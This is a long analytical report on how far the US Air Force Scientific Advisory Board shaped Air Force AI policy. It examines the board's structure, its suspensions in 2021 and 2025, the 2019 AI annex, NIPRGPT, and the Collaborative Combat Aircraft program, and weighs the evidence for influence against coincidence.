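# The Influence of the US Air Force Scientific Advisory Board on Air Force AI Policy

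## What is the Air Force Scientific Advisory Board, and how could its influence be recognized?

The Department of the Air Force Scientific Advisory Board is a panel of outside scientists and engineers that advises the Secretary of the Air Force, the civilian who heads both the Air Force and the Space Force. Its members come from universities, companies and national laboratories, and some are retired generals. The board studies questions that the Secretary picks, and it reviews the work of the Air Force Research Laboratory, but it has no power to make decisions.

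Between 2020 and 2024, the board's studies covered unintended behavior in autonomous systems, drones that fly alongside crewed fighters, responsible AI in combat, and generative AI (software that produces text, images or code). The Department of the Air Force was developing its AI policy during the same period. It is hard to establish how much of that policy came from the board, mainly because most of the board's reports are not public.

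### Origins, members and legal status

General Henry "Hap" Arnold, the wartime commander of the Army's air forces, set up the board's forerunner in 1944 under the aerodynamicist Theodore von Kármán to produce a long-range forecast of research needs. The group delivered its multi-volume report, *Toward New Horizons*, directly to Arnold. According to a Department of Defense history of the board's early years, nobody altered the conclusions to fit what the service already believed. The board still credits the report with setting many of the early Air Force's research goals.

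After the war the group became the Air Force Scientific Advisory Board, organized into standing panels for each technical field. By the early 1980s it had replaced these panels with teams each formed for a single study, and it still works that way.

The board has shrunk considerably since 2008, when it had 52 members, according to *Wise advisers help Air Force leaders navigate science*, Dean's profile for the Air Force's public affairs office. The charter of the Department of the Air Force Scientific Advisory Board, filed in May 2022, caps membership at 20, plus five permanent subcommittees of up to 15 people each. AI falls within the expertise of two subcommittees, one on command, communications and intelligence and the other on emerging science. Members serve for one to four years and receive travel costs but no pay.

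The board is legally a federal advisory committee, a panel of outside advisers under the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972. In *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*, Stuessy and Marchsteiner (2024) describe the purpose of such panels as exchanging policy ideas and giving recommendations to the government. These recommendations are not binding. Under the board's charter, the Secretary "may act upon" its advice, and only full-time officers and employees can make the resulting decisions.

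Under its charter, the board is also not meant to advise on individual purchases. It can tell the department what technology an autonomous aircraft needs, but not which company's aircraft to buy.

### How a study runs

As of 2008, by Dean's account, the Air Force collected ideas for study topics from across the service each year, and the Secretary and the Chief of Staff (the Air Force's top general) approved the final choices. This process produced about four major studies a year, plus "quick look" studies on urgent problems.

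Each study then needs terms of reference, a short document that sets out the background, the questions and the due dates. Unless a statute or the President directs otherwise, the board may not work without terms of reference approved by the Secretary of the Air Force or by one of the Pentagon's two most senior civilians. The board therefore does not choose its own subjects, which complicates any claim of influence, because a senior official is already interested in a subject, such as drones, by the time the board begins to study it.

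The next step is to form a panel, which Dean described as having a chair, a vice chair and about ten members, mostly specialists in the subject but with a few people from neighboring fields to ask awkward questions. If the board lacked some expertise, it hired consultants for the length of the study. Captains and majors arranged the briefings and visits and helped produce the reports.

A subcommittee must report its findings to the full board, not directly to the Pentagon. The board deliberates at a meeting that is open in principle, but the law allows it to be closed for classified matters. PRIA's *Air Force brain trust meets secretly on future tech* (2025), a summary of one official meeting notice, reports that the session planned for March 2025 to start that year's studies was closed for this reason.

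The board then briefs the Secretary, the Chief of Staff and other senior leaders. Its written reports go to the Defense Technical Information Center, the Pentagon's library of technical reports. Readers may have to register for access, according to the board's list of past studies. The board's charter opens its records to Freedom of Information Act requests, but the act exempts classified material.

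The public usually gets only a one- or two-page abstract of a study. Specialist reporters depend on these abstracts too. When Inside Defense covered the board's study of responsible AI, for example, it took its account of the study's aims from the abstract.

An outsider can therefore learn the study's question and main advice, but not the evidence behind the advice, the detailed recommendations, or any disagreement on the panel. Nor can an outsider learn what the Secretary said at the briefing or whether the Secretary then told anyone to act.

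The laboratory reviews are even harder to follow, because a remark in one could redirect an AI research project without appearing in a study abstract. The U.S. Air Force Scientific Advisory Board's *About the SAB*, an older description of its work, reports about five reviews a year, enough to cover essentially all of the laboratory's research portfolio every four years.

### Three other sources of advice

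People often confuse the board with three other bodies, any of which could be the actual source of a policy that seems to follow the board's advice.

The Air Force Chief Scientist is a single official with a supporting office. The Department of the Air Force places that office in the Secretariat, the Secretary's headquarters staff, and makes the Chief Scientist responsible for providing an independent perspective on scientific and technical issues. When Victoria Coleman took the post in April 2021, the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force welcomes new chief scientist* described the role as chief scientific adviser to the Secretary and to the heads of both services. The board advises almost exactly the same people, but the Chief Scientist works at headquarters and so can give advice without a formal study.

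The Air Force Studies Board has a name similar to the Scientific Advisory Board's but belongs to the National Academies, private institutions that advise the US government on science. According to the National Academies' *Air Force Studies Board*, it has linked the Academies with the Department of the Air Force since 1962 and is funded by the department. The National Academies list a study of how to test AI-enabled systems under operational conditions among its completed projects. If an Air Force rule on AI testing resembles the Scientific Advisory Board's advice, a researcher also has to compare the rule with that study.

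The Defense Innovation Board advised the whole Pentagon, not just the Air Force. It proposed the AI ethical principles that the Pentagon adopted in 2020, according to Washington Technology's *New Pentagon science-and-innovation board arrives as administration cuts research funding* (2026). The Scientific Advisory Board's responsible AI study took those principles as a starting point. In January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth approved the Defense Innovation Board's merger with another panel, the Defense Science Board. The merger did not change the Scientific Advisory Board. The Department of War's *War Department Boards Merge to Form New Science, Technology and Innovation Board* (2026) presented the merger as a way to end overlap between advisory groups. (Official documents have called the Department of Defense the Department of War since late 2025.)

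### Suspensions and renewal, 2021 to 2026

The Department of the Air Force Scientific Advisory Board has not served continuously over the last few years, although on its home page it describes its service since 1944 as continuous.

In early 2021 Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin ordered a "zero-based review" of the Pentagon's 40-plus advisory committees and suspended their work until it was over. The board's restart took 13 months, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Sandell sworn in as DAF Scientific Advisory Board Chair* (2022), and ended on March 11, 2022, when Nils Sandell took the oath as chair, which puts its beginning at about February 2021. The board lost roughly a year between its 2020 study of autonomy and its 2022 studies. Its present name dates from the same review. The U.S. Air Force reported that Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, recommended the name to recognize that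 the board also serves the Space Force.

The second interruption has lasted longer. On March 7, 2025, Hegseth's chief of staff, Joe Kasper, signed a memo that paused the Pentagon's advisory boards for a 45-day review (Bertuca, 2025, *Pentagon launches review of advisory boards*). The Department of the Air Force (2025) then cancelled the March meeting at which the year's studies were to begin.

In April Hegseth went further and ordered the removal of all members of the boards under review, except on boards whose members the President or Congress appoints. Maher (2025) reported in *Pentagon orders sweeping cuts of DOD advisory group members* that the officials responsible for each board had until April 25 to tell members their service was over. Hegseth's deputy, Stephen Feinberg, could keep individuals whom a committee needed for national security work. The Pentagon did not tell Maher whether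 it had kept anyone, so it is unclear whether any part of the Scientific Advisory Board continued through 2025.

The board's legal existence was never interrupted in the same way. Its charter expires after two years unless the Pentagon renews it, which it did in May 2024 (Department of Defense, 2024) and again on May 6, 2026 (Department of Defense, *Renewal of Department of War Federal Advisory Committee*, 2026, Federal Register notice 2026-08933). The 2026 renewal is only modest evidence that leaders wanted more of the board's advice, because it fell on the ordinary two-year schedule, but the board is a "discretionary" committee and the Pentagon could have let it lapse. Govly's summary of the notice, *Renewal of Department of the Air Force Scientific Advisory Board (DAF SAB)* (2026), lists the yearly cost as about $3.87 million including personnel. The 2022 charter estimated about $840,000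 but listed the department's personnel separately, so the two figures do not show how much the budget grew.

On July 20, 2026, the U.S. Air Force announced 14 appointments to the board, with Pamela Evans as chair and Patrick Stadter as vice chair. The appointees include people from Sandia National Laboratories, MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the defense company RTX, ExecutiveGov reported, and several once held senior posts at Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman or the Air Force's own laboratory. At least one appointee, Sandell, is not new to the board.

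By the end of July 2026, there was no public sign that the Secretary had assigned the board an AI study. The U.S. Air Force's announcement, *Department of the Air Force appoints 14 members to Scientific Advisory Board*, names no study topic, and neither did the board's home page at that time. This is weak evidence either way, because the Secretary can assign a study without publicizing it.

### What implementation figures could show

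The obvious way to measure influence is to count the recommendations that the department carried out. Dean's 2008 article called such tracking "difficult" because the board's role is advisory by law. That only partly explains the difficulty, because an agency can keep a record of advice it was free to ignore, and the government has a system for collecting such records.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which oversees federal advisory committees, runs a public database where agencies have filed yearly data on their committees since 1997 (GSA, 2023). The GSA dashboard built on those filings covers costs, members, meetings and recommendations. If the department has reported how many of the board's recommendations it accepted or carried out, the number should appear there. Neither the charter nor the board's descriptions of its own work give this number.

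Such a number would need careful reading in any case, because the department reports on itself and outside checks have found errors in the database. In a 2020 report, GAO, the audit office of Congress, found that about 29 percent of the cost entries for the 11 committees it reviewed did not match the agencies' own records. Whether an agency has "implemented" a piece of advice is harder to verify than a cost, because it is much more a matter of opinion.

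The share of the board's recommendations that the department carries out is not enough to measure the board's influence. If the department reported carrying out 80 percent, the figure would suggest that officials find the advice acceptable, but it would not show which recommendations concerned AI, which were major or trivial, or what the department would have done without the board. If a panel recommended only what its sponsor already planned, the sponsor would carry out every recommendation without the panel having influenced its decisions.

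### Four tests of influence

Because the reports are restricted and there is no usable count, the case for influence has to rest on comparing what is known of the advice with what the department did. Four questions help separate influence from coincidence.

1. Did the advice come before the decision? The date that matters is the briefing to the Secretary, which may come well before the abstract appears. Decisions, too, often come before their announcement. The department's newest AI strategy shows how useful even rough dates can be. The U.S. Space Force dates its release to April 22, 2026, about a year after Hegseth ordered the members' removal and three months before the new appointments. Any contribution from the board most likely came from its older studies.

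2. Does the policy match the advice in specific detail? The first recommendation that Inside Defense listed from the responsible AI study was to invest in physical and digital infrastructure. Almost any adviser would recommend that, so a later infrastructure budget proves little. A match means more when the department had real alternatives, for instance when it adopts a particular test method or gives a task to the same office that the board named.

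3. Did the people who made the decision credit the board? A reference in a strategy, a budget document or testimony to Congress is good evidence. General praise is not. General Norton Schwartz, then Chief of Staff, told the members in 2008 that they "truly make great contributions", which ties them to no decision in particular. Even specific credit needs some caution, since an official may cite an outside panel to support a plan that was already settled.

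4. Could another source explain the match? The candidates include the three bodies described above, and also the Air Force Research Laboratory, Congress and the companies that sell AI systems. If one of them gave the same advice earlier, the board may have done no more than reinforce it.

A board study can't have influenced a policy decision that came before it. If the study came first and shares only broad themes with the policy, that shows resemblance. Influence is documented only when a decision-maker specifically credits the study, or when the policy matches it in details that no other source explains. Secrecy makes both kinds of evidence harder to find, because a one-page abstract seldom has enough detail to establish a match and a Secretary's reasons may never be made public. When neither kind is available, the board's influence is unproven, which doesn't mean it had none.

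## Did the board shape the 2019 AI strategy, the MIT accelerator or the generative AI pilots?

The Air Force finished its 2019 AI strategy and announced the AI Accelerator, a research partnership with MIT, before the board began its 2020 to 2024 series of AI studies. Only the generative AI pilots came after a board study on the same subject, and Secretary Frank Kendall had asked for that study. The pilots are therefore the best place to look for the board's influence, although there is still little evidence of it.

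### The 2019 AI annex

The Air Force published its AI strategy on September 12, 2019, as an annex to the Pentagon's AI strategy. General David Goldfein, then Chief of Staff, and Matt Donovan, the acting Secretary, signed it, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Strategy Provides Pathway for AI Rollout* (2019). The U.S. Air Force's *Artificial Intelligence Annex to The Department of Defense Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2019) describes itself as a way to make AI a priority in the service's budget proposals and its spending plans for later years.

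The annex has five focus areas, and the Air Force put particular offices in charge of each.

| Focus area | What the Air Force planned | Offices in charge |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the technological barriers to entry | Use commercial cloud and software services, and accept commercial and open standards | Chief information officer; acquisition |
| Treat data as a strategic asset | Set standards for data good enough to train AI, and keep the data in searchable stores | Chief data officer |
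| Widen access to AI tools | Use free public algorithms, share tools across the service, and keep track of where outputs come from | Chief information officer; acquisition; Air Force Research Laboratory |
| Develop the workforce | Teach programming, place skilled people where the service needs them, and give them reasons to stay | Personnel |
| Cooperate with outside partners | Lead public discussion of the ethical, moral and legal use of military AI | AI cross-functional team; Air Force Research Laboratory |

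Most of this is groundwork for using AI, such as data, computing and skills. The Air Force called skills and culture its biggest challenge, and one remedy was to treat programming languages as equivalent to foreign languages when judging aptitude.

The annex has much less about safety. The Pentagon's strategy had a focus area on military ethics and AI safety, but the only objective in the matching part of the annex was to "engage in dialogue" on ethics, morality and law. The public text has no method for testing an autonomous system or catching unintended behavior, which the board began to study the following year.

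Any influence from the board would have to come from work older than these AI studies. The Air Force named other sources for the annex. By its account, the need for the annex arose from the following:

- the Pentagon's AI strategy and the creation of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, the office that carried out that strategy;
- directives from the Office of the Secretary of Defense;
- *Autonomous Horizons: The Way Forward*, a report that the office of the Air Force Chief Scientist published with the Air Force Research Laboratory in March 2019.

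The Air Force also said that the annex put its Science and Technology 2030 strategy into effect and supported a presidential order on American leadership in AI.

The public text of the annex does not mention the board. Because the Air Force did credit another adviser, the Chief Scientist, this omission is slightly stronger evidence that the board was not involved. But the Air Force has withheld an appendix, a guide to choosing AI projects and building prototypes, and the board's advice could have shaped it without anyone outside knowing.

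Much of the annex's content more likely came from the Air Force's own "Digital Air Force" plan, which it issued as a white paper in July 2019, two months before the annex. The plan called for linked reforms of computer systems, data management and business operations, with more shared data and more use of the cloud. Air & Space Forces Magazine described it as running along the same lines as the annex. Because the Air Force already had this plan, it did not need the board's advice to recognize the importance of data and cloud computing.

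### The indirect route through *Autonomous Horizons*

Ideas from the board could still have reached the annex through the Chief Scientist's report. *Autonomous Horizons* was originally planned as a three-volume series on autonomous systems, under two successive Chief Scientists, Mica Endsley and Greg Zacharias.

Endsley wrote the first volume, the U.S. Air Force Office of the Chief Scientist's *Autonomous Horizons* (2015), on how people and autonomous systems can work as a team. Endsley drew on about four decades of research and experience with automation, which had revealed persistent problems. For example, people who supervise an automated system tend to lose track of what is going on, and decision aids often slow people down without making them much more accurate.

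Endsley proposed "flexible autonomy", in which control of a task or a whole vehicle can pass back and forth between a person and the machine as circumstances change. People would still decide whether to use weapons.

In November 2015, Zacharias told a House subcommittee that one of the other two planned volumes would cover the science needed for machines to perceive and reason in uncertain conditions, and the other infrastructure such as communications and cybersecurity (*Advancing the Science and Acceptance of Autonomy for Future Defense Systems*, 2015). He later wrote the 2019 report that the annex cites.

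If Endsley or Zacharias served on the board before becoming Chief Scientist, they could have brought its thinking with them. But past membership would be weak evidence of the board's influence, because both were specialists with long careers who could have contributed ideas to the board as well as picked them up there. To show influence, a researcher would need to find a specific board recommendation that reappears in *Autonomous Horizons* and then in the annex.

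There is better evidence for a different panel. In the same testimony, Zacharias went through the recommendations of a 2012 report on autonomy by the Defense Science Board, which advised the whole Pentagon, and described how the Air Force had responded. That report had called for coordinated research in four areas:

- machine perception and reasoning;
- cooperation between people and autonomous systems;
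- teams of autonomous systems;
- testing.

Zacharias used those four headings to present the Air Force Research Laboratory's autonomy program to Congress. A similarly specific, credited link is missing for the Scientific Advisory Board.

The last link, from *Autonomous Horizons* to the annex, is also weak. Endsley's volume is mainly about how to design a machine that a person can work with, while the annex is mainly about data, purchasing and training. Both say that AI should support people rather than replace them, but that was a common position. The U.S. Air Force Office of the Chief Scientist also noted at the front of the 2015 volume that it has no power to set policy. The board's advice would therefore have had to pass through a second adviser before it reached anyone who could act on it.

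### Outside reaction to the annex

The day after the annex's release, Lindsey Sheppard, a fellow at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, reviewed it in CSIS's *Fly-Fight-AI*. Sheppard thought the annex gave clear direction for spending on training, data and computer systems, and welcomed its support for open-source software, which parts of the military had long distrusted. Sheppard's main criticism was that the focus areas didn't explicitly commit to modernizing the service's computers, which Sheppard considered as necessary for AI as data. Sheppard is also the only outside expert in Air & Space Forces Magazine's report on the annex, so the two publications provide only one expert's opinion.

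Sheppard's review cited two Defense Innovation Board projects as related work that the Air Force could build on, but none by the Scientific Advisory Board. The two projects were a study of how the Pentagon buys software and the one that led to the AI ethical principles. Sheppard, an outside commentator, had also complained publicly about computing before the Scientific Advisory Board's responsible AI study recommended, among other things, investment in digital infrastructure.

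There is no sign in the public record that the board influenced the annex.

### The AI Accelerator at MIT

The AI Accelerator is an Air Force program with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for AI research, development and application. It was new when Sheppard mentioned it in September 2019. The annex calls for closer ties with universities but does not name the Accelerator in its public text.

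The decision to create the Accelerator has a simpler explanation than older advice from the board, though that advice could have prompted it. The Army had set up an AI task force with a site at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. In CSIS's commentary, Sheppard treated both services' moves as part of a trend of going where the best technical people already were. Wanting to keep up with the Army, or to recruit from a leading university, would have been reason enough for the Air Force to approach MIT.

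The board might have affected the Accelerator's work after its founding through reviews of the Air Force Research Laboratory, but only if the laboratory's portfolio included Accelerator projects. The board scheduled three votes on the 2024 reviews for a closed meeting on June 25, 2024, but the agenda in the Federal Register's *Notice of Federal Advisory Committee Meeting* (2024) identifies them only by number.

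The documented link runs from the Accelerator to the board. Members of the Accelerator's staff sat on the panel for the board's 2023 study of generative AI, so people who worked on AI for the department helped write the board's advice to the department.

This was a sensible way to get expertise, and the board's charter allows serving officers and federal employees to be members alongside outsiders. But it makes the board's influence harder to trace. If the department later did what the panel recommended, the idea may have started with the department's own AI staff, who could have pressed for it anyway.

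### Kendall's request and the 2023 study

On June 22, 2023, Kendall said in an online interview with the Center for a New American Security, another Washington research institute, that he had asked the board for a quick study, by a small team, of possible military uses for tools like ChatGPT. He said he had also asked for a permanent group on AI.

Kendall was openly doubtful about the tools. According to DefenseScoop's *Kendall*, a report on the interview, he saw "limited utility in that type of AI for the military, so far", because its text could not be relied on to be true. He mentioned a lawyer whose ChatGPT-written brief cited cases that did not exist, and said the military was a long way from trusting such tools with operation orders. According to Breaking Defense's *Kendall*, which covers the same interview, he allowed that they might help with some tasks but was more interested in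 AI that recognizes patterns, picks out targets and sorts intelligence.

By then the study was nearly over. The Federal Register's *Notice of Federal Advisory Committee Meeting* (2023) scheduled the team's final briefing to the full board for June 15, a week before the interview. The briefing had an hour in a closed meeting that also covered four other studies. The study took three months, so it would have started around March. Breaking Defense reported that the board would finish its studies in July, so it is unclear whether Kendall had heard the results when he gave the interview.

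The board concluded that generative AI tools were not yet consistent with the Pentagon's AI ethical principles, under which military AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Even so, it did not advise the department to wait. It made three recommendations:

1. Run a pilot of generative AI for office work.
2. Run a classified pilot for military operations.
3. Take measures to prepare the workforce.

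The conclusion fits Kendall's doubts, but that doesn't show the board caused them. Other Pentagon officials held similar views at the time. Maynard Holliday, the Pentagon's deputy chief technology officer for critical technologies, said in June 2023 that the department would not use ChatGPT in its existing form, DefenseScoop reported. He expected the military to use models trained on its own data and running on computers it controlled. Craig Martell, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, had said in May that the technology's potential for disinformation left him "scared to death".

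The recommendation to run pilots is more useful as evidence of the board's influence, because the department could realistically have kept the tools out instead. In October 2023, about four months after the board's final briefing, one part of the department, the Space Force, temporarily banned its members from using generative AI, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. This was not necessarily a rejection of the board's advice, since a ban on unapproved tools can exist alongside a controlled pilot. But it suggests that the study had not settled the question for the whole department.

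### NIPRGPT and its replacement

The department announced its own chatbot, NIPRGPT, on June 10, 2024 (Department of the Air Force (2024)). It is named after NIPRNet, the Pentagon's network for unclassified information. Anyone with a military identity card, including civilian staff and contractors, could register to use it for tasks such as writing letters, background papers and computer code. It ran on customized versions of publicly available models. The Air Force never named the models, but they reportedly included Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude.

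The launch came almost a year after the board's briefing, so the timing allows for influence, but the content only partly matches.

NIPRGPT was a trial of generative AI for office work, as the board had recommended. Venice Goodwine, the department's chief information officer, said it would let people develop the necessary skills while the department kept looking at other products. This training aim overlaps with the board's workforce advice, but almost any organization that introduced a chatbot in 2024 would have wanted its staff to learn how to use it.

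There is no public evidence that the department ran a classified pilot like the one the board proposed. It could have run one without announcing it, so this doesn't show that officials rejected the idea. But the classified pilot offered the best chance of a distinctive match with the board's advice. Many organizations tried chatbots for office work in those years, but far fewer had any reason to pair such a trial with a classified one for military operations. Public evidence that the department did both would make the case for the board's influence much stronger.

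The board's ethical concern is also hard to find in the design of the experiment. At launch, the Air Force Research Laboratory promised "adequate safeguards" and responsible experimentation. Its example measures were computational efficiency, use of resources and compliance with security rules. These would help the department decide whether it could run a chatbot securely and efficiently on its network, but would reveal little about whether the answers were reliable or traceable, which the board had questioned.

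The Air Force Research Laboratory's launch statement presents NIPRGPT as a project of the chief information officer in partnership with the laboratory. In it, Goodwine refers to recent roundtables with industry and academia, but the statement does not mention the board. NIPRGPT was part of Dark Saber, a software platform at the laboratory's Information Directorate in Rome, New York, so the department had in-house developers to build it.

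Commercial chatbots had become popular, and leaders also wanted to give troops an approved tool so that they would not put sensitive data into unapproved ones, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Shutting Down AI Chatbot NIPRGPT*. That problem would have needed a response even if the board had never studied the subject.

More than 80,000 members of the Air Force and Space Force tried NIPRGPT in its first three months, and an Air Force spokesperson later said 700,000 people across the Pentagon had tried it. But the Army blocked NIPRGPT from its networks in April 2025 over cybersecurity and data handling, and some AI companies argued that the Air Force was wasting time and money building something it could buy.

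On December 9, 2025, the Pentagon introduced GenAI.mil, a chatbot for all of its personnel, and the Air Force set NIPRGPT to close on December 31. The laboratory had always described NIPRGPT as a bridge to commercial tools, so its closure does not necessarily mean it failed. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that GenAI.mil started with only Google's Gemini and that the Pentagon later added ChatGPT. Like NIPRGPT, GenAI.mil is not for classified data.

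The Air Force spokesperson said that lessons from NIPRGPT had been "foundational" in setting requirements, guardrails and governance for both the department and the Pentagon. The spokesperson was crediting the experiment, not the study that came before it. The statement suggests that a pilot can shape policy, which supports the board's recommendation, but the public evidence does not establish that the recommendation led to the pilot. NIPRGPT resembles one part of the board's advice, and the department had several other reasons to build it.

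### The permanent AI group

Kendall also asked for a permanent group to survey AI technologies and help the department adopt them as quickly as possible. This group could have mattered more than the study because, unlike the board's usual study teams, it could have followed the technology and the department's response to earlier advice from year to year.

Kendall could have started such a group himself. Under the 2022 charter of the Department of the Air Force Scientific Advisory Board, the Secretary of the Air Force can create a subcommittee with a written decision and terms of reference. The Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Defense must then approve each member. The charter, which predates Kendall's request, lists five permanent subcommittees, none of which deals only with AI.

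There is no clear public sign that the group formed. The next meeting after the summer was the obvious occasion to introduce it, but the Federal Register's *Notice of Federal Advisory Committee Meeting* (2023) for September 11 lists only a status update and the start of four new studies. Inside Defense reported that the studies were on operational security, the protection of critical technology, strategic competition and "war winning weapons". The June 2024 agenda has no item for an AI group either. These agendas are only weak evidence that the group didn't form, because it could have met separately and some of the June items were untitled technology briefings.

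Kendall does not seem to have returned in public to the idea of a permanent group. When he spoke at length about AI at the Reagan National Defense Forum in December 2023, he argued that the law of armed conflict applies to people, not machines, so the task was to decide who is responsible for what an AI system does. He also said that the government needed the expertise to understand the technology in detail, which was close to the purpose of the group he had requested six months earlier. The U.S. Air Force's *DAF leaders emphasize adapting AI for warfighting success* (2023) reports these remarks but does not mention the board, its study or a permanent group.

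If the group existed, Hegseth's April 2025 order to remove the boards' members would probably have ended or emptied it. The U.S. Air Force did not mention an AI group when it announced the new members in July 2026.

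## Did the board shape the Collaborative Combat Aircraft program?

The Department of the Air Force had adopted the main idea of the Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), an uncrewed jet that flies with a crewed fighter, before the board studied it in 2022. The board could still have affected important details, such as testing or the division of work between pilot and software. But the study's recommendations are not public, and the best-known accounts of the program's origins credit other organizations.

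### How a CCA divides the work

A CCA is semi-autonomous, which means a person decides what it should do and software works out how to do it. For example, the pilot of a crewed fighter might direct a CCA to intercept an approaching aircraft without steering it there. The Air Force wants this arrangement because a pilot flying one aircraft has little attention to spare for others.

The software has two layers, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* (2026). The flight autonomy software, which includes the autopilot, handles the basics of flying. The mission autonomy software is an "AI pilot" that takes simple directions from a person, chooses specific maneuvers and controls the flight software.

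The table sets the board's work beside the program's main decisions.

| Date | The board | The CCA program and its forerunners |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | Receives a quick study on choosing prototypes | Skyborg, a drone-teaming project, is already one of the chosen prototypes |
| July 2020 | Due to brief leaders on unintended behavior in autonomous systems | |
| October 2022 | Due to finish its CCA study | Kendall has already suggested one to five CCAs per fighter |
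| November 2022 | | Generals describe draft requirements and prepare to start a formal program |
| April 2024 | | The Air Force picks Anduril and General Atomics to build test aircraft |
| June 2024 | Schedules votes on its laboratory reviews for that year | |
| April 2025 | Hegseth orders the removal of advisory board members | |
| June 2026 | | The Air Force awards production contracts |
| July 2026 | The Air Force announces 14 appointments | |

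### The 2020 study of unintended behavior

The board's first relevant study was about autonomous systems in general. Its terms of reference are in *Air Force Communications in the Future Operating Environment* (2019), a board file that covers three studies and is named after the first of the three. The Air Force expected to use far more autonomy, and it pointed to failures in commercial systems such as airport luggage handling and self-driving cars.

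The Air Force asked the panel to address the problem that some autonomous systems, which it called "near infinite state systems", have too many possible states to test fully. Even 30 on/off inputs allow more than a billion combinations. An autonomous aircraft's inputs can take many values, and its software may adapt during a flight, so its behavior can also depend on what happened earlier. The Air Force added that an enemy could cause further unintended behavior by tampering with the input data or attacking the decision-making software.

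The Air Force asked the panel to classify unintended behaviors and trace their causes, review methods for assessing logic errors in very complex software, and evaluate software designs that make such errors easier to find. It also asked for ways to detect and avoid unintended behavior "beyond simple run-time limiters".

A run-time limiter is a basic form of run-time assurance, which means monitoring an autonomous system while it operates and stepping in when it leaves safe limits. Suppose AI software is flying a drone that must never go below 1,000 feet. A separate monitor checks the drone's height and rate of descent every half second. If the drone is in danger, the monitor switches control from the AI to a fallback program that can only level the wings and pull up. The drone is descending at 300 feet per second, and the pull-up takes four seconds to reduce that rate steadily to zero.

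- During the pull-up, the drone descends at an average of 150 feet per second, so it loses 600 feet.
- It can lose another 150 feet between one check and the next.
- The monitor therefore has to step in at 1,000 + 600 + 150 = 1,750 feet.

A cruder limiter that waited until the drone reached 1,000 feet would act too late, and the drone would level off at 400 feet or lower.

With this method, engineers need to show that the monitor and the fallback work, rather than predict everything the AI might do. Both parts can be simple enough to test thoroughly. But the method only covers dangers that engineers can define in advance and that have a safe fallback. A drone that attacked the wrong aircraft at 20,000 feet would not trigger this monitor. The monitor also needs correct data. If the drone weighs more than the figure the monitor uses, the pull-up could take longer than four seconds.

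The board also heard from outside specialists on how testing can help avoid unintended behavior. *Briefing to the Air Force Scientific Advisory Board* (Wojton and Porter, 2020) presented work on this from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research center that advises the Pentagon. The institute was already developing its own framework, so if CCA testers later used similar methods, they could have learned them from the institute without the board's help.

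The 2020 study came early enough to influence the CCA's software, but the timing does not show that it did. Much of that software came from a project that was already under way.

### Skyborg and the study of prototypes

That project was Skyborg, which developed software for drones that fly with crewed fighters. It was one of the first three Vanguards, research prototypes that the Air Force hoped to turn into formal programs with their own budgets.

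In 2020 the Air Force asked the board for a "quick look" study of how to choose and manage Vanguards. The board's terms of reference show that the Air Force had already chosen Skyborg as a Vanguard by then. The panel was to use one or two of the first Vanguards as case studies, compare the Air Force's process with those of other government bodies and companies, and recommend better ways to select later Vanguards and move them into formal programs.

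Skyborg did make that move. Its central software, the autonomy core, flew on four types of aircraft. In the U.S. Air Force's *Senior Leaders hold Background Briefing on Collaborative Combat Aircraft* (2022), Brigadier General Dale White, who was in charge of buying fighters and advanced aircraft, called it "a direct lift" into the CCA program. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) says it ran Skyborg as a joint team with the Air Force's acquisition center, and White said some of the laboratory's people worked inside his division.

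The board may well have recommended this kind of joint team, since the Air Force had asked it how to get prototypes out of the laboratory. But Vanguards were meant to do that from the start, and the people running Skyborg had good reason to bring in the acquisition staff anyway. The quick study is more likely to have affected how the Air Force chose later Vanguards than what Skyborg contributed to the CCA.

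### The 2022 study

The board studied the CCA itself in 2022, alongside its study of responsible AI. The concept was already department policy by then. In a description of the study quoted by Defense Daily in October 2022, the Air Force said the aircraft would carry a varied mix of sensors and weapons, cost much less than the crewed fighter, and take "high level direction from the pilot". These are still the main features of the program. Kendall had also suggested that each new fighter could lead one to five CCAs.

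The Air Force wanted the panel to work out the details of the concept. It asked how CCAs should operate with the planned new fighter, what technology they would need and how to invest in it. It also asked the panel to assess different ways for the pilot and AI to divide tasks such as tracking friendly and hostile aircraft, assigning weapons to targets and carrying out attacks.

The board had the most room to influence the division of tasks between pilot and AI, because the department had real alternatives. For instance, a pilot could approve every shot, or could set conditions and let the AI choose among the targets that met them.

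The public abstract of the Air Force Scientific Advisory Board's *Collaborative Combat Aircraft for Next Generation Air Dominance* (2023) is too short to show whether the program adopted a division of tasks that the board had recommended. It does confirm that the panel considered alternative divisions, assessed technology risks, explored testing standards and proposed investments. Readers have to contact the board's offices for the recommendations.

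The abstract does show that ideas passed from the department to the board. The panel reviewed the work of the teams planning Kendall's "operational imperatives", a list of problems he wanted the department to solve first. The fourth imperative covered the new fighter and the drones that would fly with it.

Four generals described that planning to reporters on November 17, 2022, about a month after the board's study was due. Major General Scott Jobe, who led the fourth imperative's team with White, said the planners had already drafted classified requirements for the aircraft. F-22 and F-35 pilots had controlled CCAs in simulations, including practice attacks. White said he and the general responsible for funding had been working on the project for a couple of years. The board finished its study too late to have started any of this work.

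The board's study could still have made leaders more willing to pay for the program. According to the U.S. Air Force's transcript, Jobe said that "multiple independent studies" had shown CCAs would make the service more effective, which left the planners "highly, highly confident". He did not name the studies in that remark. The board's study is one candidate, although the Air Force had mainly asked the board how to use CCAs, not whether they were worth having. Another is *Five Imperatives for Developing Collaborative Combat Aircraft*, which the Mitchell Institute, an airpower research institute, published in October 2022. Even if Jobe meant the board's study, he was describing support for a plan that already existed.

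Inside Defense called the board "influential" when it reported that the recommendations were nearly ready. That was a reporter's general description, made before anyone could have acted on the recommendations.

### The 2024 contracts and the laboratory review

On April 24, 2024, the Air Force chose Anduril, a young company backed by venture capital, and General Atomics, an established drone maker, to build test aircraft for the first version of the CCA. It had paid five companies, including these two, to work on designs. The choice of companies is unlikely to show the board's influence, because the board's charter keeps it out of individual purchases.

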